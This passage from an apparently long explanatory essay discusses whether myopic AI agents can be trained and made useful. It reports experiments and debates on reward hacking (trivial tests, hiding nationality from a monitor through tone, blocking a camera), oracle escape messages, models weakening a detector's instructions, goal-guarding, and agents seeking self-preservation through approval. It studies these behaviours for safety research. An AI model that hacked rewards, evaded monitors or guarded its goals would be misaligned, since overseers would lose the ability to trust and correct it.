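Defecting is better by 0.5 in each kind of phase, but cooperating looks better overall because most cooperation happened in the good phases.

In the runs that failed, the estimated value of both actions stayed around −0.07. Cooperating averages −0.07 if 7% of cooperative acts follow a defection, and defecting does if 43% of defections follow a cooperative act. Because an agent switches from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, these percentages imply that it cooperates about 86% of the time. Krueger and colleagues observed cooperation rates of 80–90% in the failed runs they plotted.

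The Q-learning agents cooperated only when the researchers gave them an invented memory of a bad experience with defecting and made them start as if they had just cooperated. From this start, the agents in some runs were still mostly cooperating after 50,000 steps. People often cite the result without mentioning these starting conditions, which are its main qualification.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever agent comes next. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning runs produced mostly cooperative behaviour. In population-based training, it reduced cooperation to near the level of the basic algorithm, though agents in populations of 10 with $T = 1$ still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

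A second set of experiments used a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the recommendations used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy, it caused extra shift only when accuracy was above about 60%. Context swapping did not help here. Some shift is guaranteed by the simulation's design, so the experiments measure how much population-based training adds to it.

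These experiments show that setting γ to zero in an algorithm doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. They provide little evidence about the agents' goals, because an agent whose whole policy is one number doesn't represent its successor and so can't value that successor. In the terms of the argument for indifference, the cooperative agents were products of a process that selected for helping, rather than one-step agents that decided to help a successor.

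One of the test's inventors later proposed using it to find out whether language models act to influence their own future inputs. Researchers who experimented with steering language models towards short-sighted or far-sighted behaviour wrote that they knew of no robust test of whether training on human feedback makes a model more far-sighted.

Some developers now deliberately lengthen the horizon over which an agent is trained to maximise reward. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) presents LaMer, a method that trains language agents across episodes so that they explore early and use what they learn later. An agent trained this way has a direct incentive to give up reward in one episode to gain more in another, so training would have failed if the agent pursued only its immediate reward.

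### Whether learned choices look causal

The argument for indifference also requires causal reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study how learners behave when their reward depends on their policy as well as on the action they take. For example, careful driving may be best for a self-driving car on any given day, but if other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it.

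The paper studies value-based learners, such as Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. The main theorem assumes that the learner eventually almost always picks the action it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Under these assumptions, if the policy converges, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting.

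In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent one 5. The predictor knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Taking one box is then worth $10p$ and taking both is worth $10p + 5$. The average reward of the whole policy is

$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.$$

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because an agent following it would get 15 by taking both boxes on any single occasion. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5. So if a value-based learner settles on a policy, it settles on the one CDT recommends.

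This supports the hope that training produces agents that behave causally, but the result depends on how the predictor works. If it predicts each individual choice with 99% accuracy, as in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that tries both options will find that taking one box earns far more on average and will learn to do that, as EDT recommends. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem, because each action has its own distribution of rewards. The learner cannot detect that its choice did not cause the contents of the box.

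In the button game, whether a learner defects against its predecessor depends on which cases it has experienced. It will learn to press if it tries both actions while its predecessors' behaviour stays the same, but to refrain if its experience includes only cases in which it and its predecessor made the same choice.

The theorem is consistent with the Q-learning runs in which agents cooperated. Those agents kept exploring at a constant rate, and their policies can't have settled on cooperation. If they had, the agents' occasional defections would have yielded a reward of about 0.45 on average, making defecting look better than cooperating. Instead, the agents repeatedly tried defecting, got worse results and went back to cooperating.

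Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities you will go to, and you survive only by going to the other. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half of the time. A learner that takes the action it estimates to be best, except for occasional exploration, can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. Other problems have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent and its copy each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is then ratifiable, even though each would get more if both chose *a*.

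If a learner stops exploring, the theorem guarantees only a weaker condition. Any policy that always takes the same action satisfies that condition, including one that always takes one box. The results don't cover policy-gradient methods or learners that build a model of the world and plan with it. They also describe how a policy responds to its rewards during learning, but a system that has learned to reason in words could apply a different decision theory to a case that wasn't in its training.

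### Rare scores and harmful guesses

The learning that worried Trazzi would be slow. The counterfactual oracle gets a real score only when there is an erasure, which happens with probability ε. If ε = 0.001, the oracle must answer 1,000 questions on average to get one real score, and about 10 million to get 10,000.

Learning from the zeros in the other rounds slows the oracle down. Suppose two answers to a recurring question would score 0.8 and 0.6. With the zeros included, their average rewards are 0.0008 and 0.0006, and luck mostly determines which looks better at first. The oracle would need to try each answer about 100,000 times before the difference was twice its standard error. If it ignored the zeros, it would need only one scored trial of each answer, which takes about 1,000 tries.

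The zeros cause even more trouble under a scoring rule such as $-(F-o)^2$, where 0 is the best possible score. An answer that has never coincided with an erasure then appears to have a perfect score, so the oracle would favour answers that nobody has checked.

Trazzi accepted the remedy of skipping the learning step in unscored rounds, which removes the misleading zeros. According to Trazzi, Armstrong thought that a reward of zero already amounted to skipping the step, or at worst slowed learning down. Even with skipping, real scores remain just as rare, and people still read the answers in the unscored rounds, which occur with probability 1 − ε. Someone in the discussion suggested that a random escape message would be harmless if people read it only when it earned a reward, but in this design they read only the answers that earn nothing.

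Let $h$ be the chance that an exploring oracle happens to produce a message that persuades its readers to release it. People read roughly $h/ε$ such messages for each score the oracle learns from. If $h$ is one in a million and ε is 0.001, they read roughly ten while the oracle collects its 10,000 scores. In Trazzi's worst case, $h$ is about as large as ε, and people read about one such message for every score.

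Nobody knows how large $h$ is. It is negligible for random typing, which has about a 1 in $10^{143}$ chance of producing a particular 100-character message from 26 letters and a space. But many different messages might work, and a system that has learned from human writing doesn't type at random.

A safer plan is to train the oracle before anyone relies on its answers, then use the occasional scores to keep it up to date. Trazzi agreed that this should work but thought it was no longer very original. Others pointed out, as Paul Christiano had, that the scored answers are a fair sample of all the oracle's answers, because the scored rounds are chosen at random after the oracle has answered and it can't predict the choice. Ordinary training data, by contrast, can become out of date or differ from real use in ways that developers miss.

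Random checks are good for finding frequent errors, but an oracle with the goal of escaping may need only one successful message. With ε = 0.001, there is a 99.9% chance that people will read its first attempt and that no training will follow. The checks therefore do little to deter an oracle with a longer-term goal. An oracle that maximises only its current score has no reason to try to escape, so the design still relies on training having produced that goal.

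### Reward on this episode or beyond it

By 2026, researchers were asking a similar question about language models, namely which reward a model would pursue if training led it to pursue reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward seeker seeks reward only for the current training episode, so it is a one-step agent if the episode has one step. A beyond-episode reward seeker seeks reward for a wider "self", such as every instance that runs on the same parameters, so it would care about its successors.

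One reason to expect the wider goal is that a model learns from human writing before it learns from rewards. People usually write about an AI system as a single thing with a name, and some developers train their models to have a stable character across conversations. A model that starts to seek reward might therefore seek it for everything that shares its name, and training would not correct this if the episodes are isolated.

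A little evidence supports this. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its tasks, then asked it to write instructions for a system that detects such behaviour. The model reasoned about how to weaken the instructions subtly, although nobody would use the detector on the current episode. This shows that such reasoning can occur, but not how common it is, because the researchers had trained the model to misbehave.

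The main counterargument is that developers are likely to let episodes interact, which would penalise seeking reward beyond the current episode. Some already experiment with "confessions", in which a model gets a separate reward for reporting honestly on what it did in an earlier episode. Suppose an honest confession earns 1 and a false one earns 0, but honesty leads the developers to fix a loophole that would have brought the model's later instances a total of 5. An on-episode reward seeker confesses, while a beyond-episode reward seeker lies and gets 0, so the update makes lying less likely. Similarly, when several instances work on the same program and each is rewarded for its own part, an instance that neglects its own part to help the others loses reward.

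These losses could change the model's goal or teach it to protect that goal. Training may change this goal more easily than most long-term goals, because both kinds of reward seeker want reward and differ only in whether they count reward beyond the current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker also finds opportunities during training that tempt it to reveal its goal. By contrast, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips can't achieve much during training, so it loses little by waiting.

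On the other hand, a reward seeker already has to understand how its trainers judge it, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. Developers could also favour goal-guarding models if they discard those that misbehave visibly in tests, because models that hide their goals are more likely to remain. An on-episode reward seeker might also change after training, for example by reading notes that other instances have left. It has little reason to resist a gradual shift that doesn't reduce its current reward, just as a one-step agent doesn't defend its goal.

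The researcher who set out these arguments gave tentative probabilities for models in the near future:

| Kind of reward seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, guards its goal | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, does not guard its goal | 20% |

The figures add up to 100% because they compare only these three kinds, so they don't give the chance that a model will seek reward at all. They are personal judgements based on the beliefs that near-future models will be poor at guarding their goals, that their idea of who they are is easy to change, and that training episodes will interact to some extent. On these figures, a reward seeker would still have a 45% chance of caring about reward beyond its episode.

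Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a similar view of fitness-seekers, a broader group of systems that pursue reward or something else that helps a behaviour survive training. According to the report, fitness-seekers are probably more likely to emerge than classic schemers, which fake good behaviour to gain power later. They are also probably easier to defend against, partly because their instances generally don't share a goal. The report still warns that vastly superhuman fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

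Another variant seeks only the return on its current action. In policy-gradient training, the return on an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, often discounted. If a language model gets a single reward at the end of an episode, with no discount, every action in the episode has the same return. A model that seeks the return on its action then behaves the same as one that seeks reward on the episode, so training can't favour one over the other.

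Valuing the reward of the whole episode differs from valuing only the return on the current action when rewards arrive at several points. Suppose an agent at step 3 can give up 1 of its current reward to raise the recorded reward of step 1 by 5. It does so if it values the whole episode, but not if it values only the return on its current action, because that return doesn't include earlier rewards. Details of training, such as limits on how much any one action can change the parameters, can also give actions in the same episode slightly different incentives.

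An agent of this kind might be safer, since it could hardly take over in a single action and would have less reason to coordinate its separate actions. But it is a one-step agent only if γ is zero or the episode contains no later reward. If it has 50 weeks of rewards ahead, its return includes them, so it has the usual reason to stay in operation. Developers might make it more short-sighted by adding an overseer's approval to the return on each action, as in the method of Farquhar and colleagues.

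All these estimates concern models that seek reward, and training may not produce such a model. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever reasoning led the robot to do so, which may have been about the rubbish and not the button. Learning later what the button does would not necessarily make the robot want to press it. The robot might care whether the floors are clean next year, even though every reward it received was immediate.

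One proposed way to find out a model's goals is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model control of its own parameters and training process in a sealed environment and see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. A model whose goals concern only the current episode loses nothing by accepting, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it, but a model with longer-term goals has a reason to decline. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer, and training models to pass the test would also teach them not to believe the offer.

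Testing behaviour may never be enough to ensure that a system is short-sighted. A reply in the comments on *Open Problems with Myopia* cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues as a reason to think that rewarding short-sighted behaviour is an extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, way to make a system short-sighted. It recommends training that examines how the system works inside. To do this, an overseer would need to know what a one-step goal looks like in a network's parameters, and the reply acknowledges that nobody yet understands this well enough.

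## Whether a one-step agent can do work that needs planning

Even if developers managed to train a one-step agent, it might not be useful. Most valuable work includes steps whose benefits come later. A programmer writes tests before the code, and a scientist may spend a month learning a method before using it. An agent that counts only its current reward has no reason to do either unless doing so increases that reward, which is why Thornley expects such an agent to get little done.

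The agent in the earlier example could give up 1 unit of reward to write a note that would help tomorrow's version choose the better job. A one-step agent values writing the note at −1, so it doesn't write it.

### Approval in place of later results

The main reply is that someone else can look ahead for the agent. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which are act-based in the sense discussed in the 2019 exchange. The agent's current reward includes an overseer's approval, which stands in for later results.

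Suppose the overseer of the note-writing agent correctly estimates tomorrow's reward at 9.4 with the note and 5.8 without it, and gives today's agent that number as approval. Writing the note is worth 9.4 − 1 = 8.4 to the agent, and not writing it is worth 5.8, so the one-step agent writes the note even though it still places no value on what happens tomorrow. It would also write the note if the overseer's estimates were quite inaccurate, as long as the estimate with the note was more than 1 higher than the estimate without it.

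Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, say that Christiano was aiming at something similar to their own method, which they formalised and tested. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state $s$, training favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

the sum of the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. As the theorem about control incentives showed, an agent with this objective has no incentive to control later states.

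The paper also proves that this objective can lead to good long-term plans. Suppose the approval equals the expected later reward if some expert took over after the agent's action. The agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it can always copy the expert's next action. If the expert's policy is the best possible, the agent's is too. These results assume that somebody can provide such approval, which is the main difficulty.

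### Cheating across several steps

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it, and a multi-step hack needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary training can find such hacks because a reward at the end also reinforces the steps that prepared for it. Under MONA, each preparatory step has to earn its own reward.

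David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the overseer doesn't have to notice the hack. The preparation for it usually looks odd, and an overseer who sees no point in it will rate it below a normal action.

The team tested this by comparing MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same feedback at every step and differed only in whether later rewards also reinforced earlier actions.

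#### Writing tests and then code

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing the code. Another copy of the model, which the researchers did not train further, scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The training set had 649 problems and the evaluation set had 500. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

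After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the agent's code returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on code that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and actually sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned a higher measured reward, but MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

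Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that MONA's objective gives the agent no incentive to write them, and that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. So the experiment supports the claim that MONA removes the incentive to prepare an easy second step, but the higher scores for thoroughness and the model's existing habits probably also contributed to the good tests.

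MONA also did not prevent a hack that took only one step. In the second step, the agent could write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. Lindner said this sometimes happened, and that the length penalty was meant to discourage it.

#### Loan decisions

The second environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised an invented loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

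The researchers built the data so that knowing an applicant's nationality would help an agent decide correctly. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, and reversed 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. An agent that used only income and expenses could be right 70% of the time, while one that knew the nationality could always be right. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

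MONA reached roughly this score, and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. Both received almost no penalty from the monitor, averaging below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary said she had "very little disposable income".

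To check that tone was affecting the decisions, the researchers swapped nationalities throughout the data without changing anything else, including the correct answers. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. They ran each method five times. In one experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent gained by mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training, which would mean that the monitor had little to do with the result.

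#### Blocking the camera

The third environment was a small grid, usually 4 by 4 squares, with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first as well. An honest route of 5 steps would earn 0.95, while a hack of 20 steps would earn 1.80.

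Here the researchers could vary the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent's training counted rewards. Agents did not block the camera with a horizon of 1, which is MONA, but increasingly did so as the horizon grew. The approval came from a policy that did the task as intended, and the researchers added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. Noisy approval made agents with short horizons worse at the task, but even with a lot of noise, agents did well without hacking at some horizon. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

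MONA could also train an agent out of a hack it had already learned. When training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA taught it to push in a single box, which took about as long as learning the task from scratch. MONA's success therefore didn't depend on keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

These tests were small, with language models that acted for two steps and long tasks set on a toy grid. The team also tried a series of auctions in which two agents could collude, but ordinary training never produced stable collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. Like the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, these tests show which behaviour training reinforces but don't show what the agents value.

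### When approval depends on what happens

The forecast in $r^A$ has to come from the overseer's judgement before anybody sees what the action leads to, even though results are more reliable than forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of approval based on results with the loans. A frozen model, meaning one that training no longer changed, read each summary and made the decision, and they used its score as approval for the summary.

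The hack returned even though the agent's training still covered only one step. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to favour Welsh applicants.

The frozen model is in the position of a successor whose behaviour determines the current reward, a case the argument for indifference excluded. Freezing the model stops it adapting to the agent, but the agent can still learn to steer it.

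The paper ranks ways of arriving at approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rewards only steps in plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Rewards only steps whose value the overseer can see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may predict a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
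| Finishes the task themselves and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | Gives nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the AI finish the task in reality | Amounts to ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method, which the team expects to suit many cases. Overseers can often recognise a good plan they could not have devised themselves.

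### What the restriction costs

An agent guided by the overseer's foresight won't learn a brilliant plan that the overseer can't appreciate. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it was helped by a move that top players at first took for a blunder, the 37th of the second game. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for MONA to learn such a move. In Go this is only a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring plan that the overseer doesn't understand could be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer can't tell which.

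Designers also have to choose the size of a step. Each step should be small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it, but nobody knows how small that is for a vastly superhuman system. Designers can also count rewards over several steps before relying on approval, which tends to make the agent more capable but gives it more opportunity to hack its reward.

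The 2025 paper advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first. It did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, but presented it as preparation for systems whose hacks people can no longer detect. One example is an agent that earns money by sending ransomware. A simple scanner would catch the malicious code, but ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code until the scanner missed it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by compressing its code unless compression looks useful to the overseer.

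MONA also does not correct goals that a model acquires outside reinforcement learning. If developers have given a model a persistent character, it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Carlsmith thinks training a model to pursue long-term goals makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely, even if the training uses short episodes to produce long-term optimisation. Training with far-sighted approval could have this effect, depending on whether the model learns to pursue the distant result or only the approval.

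### Approval as a reason to keep successors

An overseer's approval can give a one-step agent a reason to protect its successors. Suppose making a backup copy reduces an agent's immediate reward by 0.1, and the overseer gives 0.3 more approval to making the copy than to not making it, because the project will need the system next week. The agent makes the copy. If the overseer instead gives 0.3 more approval to permanent shutdown, the agent shuts down. Under the argument for indifference, the agent's motive for protecting its successors must come from its current reward, but the agent may still do everything that a self-preserving agent would do.

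The source of the motive to keep a copy matters when the overseer changes their mind. A patient agent has its own reason to keep a copy, so it might hide one from an overseer who wanted none. The one-step agent would not give up any reward to hide one. But before the overseer has decided its approval, it may try to persuade the overseer to want the copy, if a request for a copy would then score better.

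An overseer who thinks about usefulness will often want the system to keep running. The argument that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" applies to the overseer's reasoning as well as the agent's. In an online debate about approval, one participant who was otherwise hopeful about the idea conceded that he would not approve of actions that broke the agent, and that it would therefore pursue at least some self-preservation.

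How strongly approval rewards self-preservation depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Under the first method in the table, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves, so the agent's survival makes little difference to their forecast unless they would use it as a tool. Under the second, they imagine the agent carrying on, so they give less approval to an action that disables it. Suppose the remaining work is worth 10, and a backup raises the chance that the agent can finish it from 80% to 95%. An overseer using the second method gives the backup 1.5 more approval than doing nothing. An overseer who imagines doing the remaining work without the agent gives the backup no extra approval. Designers who want to avoid rewarding self-preservation therefore have a reason to prefer the first, more restrictive method, or to tell overseers to leave the agent's survival out of their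 forecasts.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo doubted in 2020 that replacing rewards with approval gains anything. He argued that if the reward function were ideal, the best approval an overseer could give an action would be the total reward that follows from it if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Whether it is trained on rewards or approval, an agent has to estimate this total to choose well, so it would need to think about the distant future even if its training were short-sighted.

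This doesn't conflict with the argument for indifference, which is about what an agent values, not how far ahead it thinks. But Ngo's point shows that a useful one-step agent will probably have all the skills it would need to make long-term plans of its own if its goal ever changed.

He also pointed out a formal equivalence. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the next state. Define a reward function

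$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

A patient agent that maximises $R$ over the long run ranks actions the same way as a one-step agent that maximises $M$. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the overseer gives an approval of 8 to preparing for tomorrow's work and 6 to skipping the preparation. Tomorrow's best action will earn an approval of 10 after preparation and 5 without it. The formula for $R$ subtracts γ times tomorrow's best approval from today's approval, so today's reward is 8 − 9 = −1 for preparing and 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 for skipping. The patient agent adds tomorrow's discounted value to these rewards and gets −1 + 9 = 8 and 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, which are the original approval scores.

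Ngo concluded that any short-sighted training has a far-sighted counterpart. But the subtracted term in $R$ cancels whatever the agent could gain by reaching a state that brings more approval. The counterpart is therefore an unusual far-sighted agent, which gives its successors no more weight than they have in the approval. One critic objected that an agent that maximised randomly assigned action scores would also be optimal for some reward function, yet there would be no reason to expect it to seek power. Another saw no point in the conversion, because approval already identifies which action deserves the credit, and with the equivalent rewards the agent would have to work this out again.

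Ngo's practical objection was that approval puts too much work on the overseer. If an agent sends an email, for example, the overseer has to decide immediately whether that was a good idea. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait to see how the email turned out and reward the agent then, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. If overseers wait for the outcome before giving approval, they lose much of the protection, because a series of actions that together mislead them will all receive high approval. The later loan experiment, in which approval depended on the frozen model's decision, is a small example of what he feared.

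Even overseers who judge a step without waiting for its results may be deceived by what they imagine will follow. Filan put this objection to Lindner, using a version of Ngo's propaganda example in which the overseer reads only the first paragraph of a book and approves of the book they imagine. The approval then reinforces the first step of a harmful plan, although training covers only one step.

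The strongest reply Ngo received was that a small error in approval is less likely to make a catastrophe optimal than a small error in a reward function, because an agent that maximises reward over a long period will look for extreme ways to collect it. In one well-known case, an AI in a boat-racing game drove in circles instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of this.

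Ngo was unpersuaded and argued that if an overseer approves of whatever they expect to produce more berries, the agent learns to gain power to get berries, much as it would if its reward were the number of berries. The respondent answered that the overseer would disapprove when they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that an attentive overseer could just as easily withhold a reward.

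Ngo and the respondent came to agree that the dispute depends on whether overseers can judge an action without just estimating its consequences. The respondent thought overseers could do this if they were more capable than the agent. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, the human judge and one system together oversee the other, so an agent could surpass any human without surpassing its overseer. Ngo wanted to see how that would work in detail before accepting it.

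MONA's experiments support the respondent on one point, because the same imperfect feedback led to hacks when training passed later rewards back to earlier actions, but not when it didn't. They don't show whether overseers can judge work far beyond their own abilities.

### Whether such an agent is a natural kind of system

In 2021, the disagreement shifted from training to the agents themselves. Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) argued that a simple and natural kind of agent can do everything people want from a powerful AI without having a reason to deceive them. Such an agent's goal concerns only its own output, not what the output causes. His main example was again an agent that imitates HCH, an imagined person who can consult simulated copies of themselves. The agent might reason at length about distant consequences, because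 HCH would, but only to work out what HCH would answer.

This goal is narrower than a one-step reward, because an agent whose goal is for its answer to match another gains nothing from a false score.

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the proposal to belling the cat, the fable in which the mice agree on a plan that none of them can carry out. He asked how such an agent would design a complicated nanosystem, a machine built from molecular parts that has to work in the physical world for hours or days. He thought that calling the components short-sighted doesn't help, because solving the problem requires looking far ahead.

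A commenter, TekhneMakre, read this as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans reliably bring about particular distant results, something in the AI must have reasoned about distant results. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading. Another commenter supported it with an everyday example. Someone who always reaches the shop, whichever of two roads is closed, must respond differently to the two closures. A plan that could change the world would face far more such obstacles.

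Hubinger accepted the law but denied that it counted against him, since his agent would do this reasoning. John Wentworth, trying to locate the disagreement, took Yudkowsky to mean that a short-sighted solver can't solve a problem that inherently requires a long view, and that any apparent exception has put the long view somewhere else, such as in HCH. On this reading, that other part would be either dangerous or not capable enough. Hubinger considered HCH safe but agreed that it was probably not capable enough, and he suggested more powerful goals of the same type.

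In approval-based training, the overseer provides the foresight, which is the kind of shift Wentworth described. An agent trained with MONA can only make choices as far-sighted as the approval it receives, unless its training has taught it goals of its own.

A commenter called dxu, who didn't fully endorse Yudkowsky's objection, argued on his behalf that deception is one of many strategies a planner discovers when it works out how to get results. A copy accurate enough to inherit the useful planning would inherit the deception too, and separating wanted strategies from unwanted ones would be as hard as giving an AI human values. Hubinger replied in the thread under evhub's post that nobody should imitate a process that would deceive them. He said a safe process is worth imitating rather than running because processes like HCH would take far too long to run.

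TekhneMakre doubted that an agent could have the planning without the goals, because a system that imitates a far-sighted thinker has to reason about distant consequences, which already makes it close to a system that pursues some of them. Hubinger agreed that this may happen by default, but not that it must. He offered LCDT as proof that the kind of agent he proposed is possible, though he thought it too complicated to be the final answer because it has to specify what counts as an agent.

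Edouard Harris restated the dispute using the example of a trustworthy man called Bob. If a computer could run an exact copy of Bob's mind a million times faster, the copy might well solve AI safety. An AI that imitated Bob would be the practical substitute for that copy. Yudkowsky answered that people will build a dangerous AI by easier means long before anyone can make an accurate enough imitation, and that inaccurate imitations would kill everyone if people relied on them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger thought this was a fair objection to plain imitation, since a system that merely behaves like Bob may have other goals. His own proposal requires a system whose actual goal is to imitate, and he expected training one to be the hardest part.
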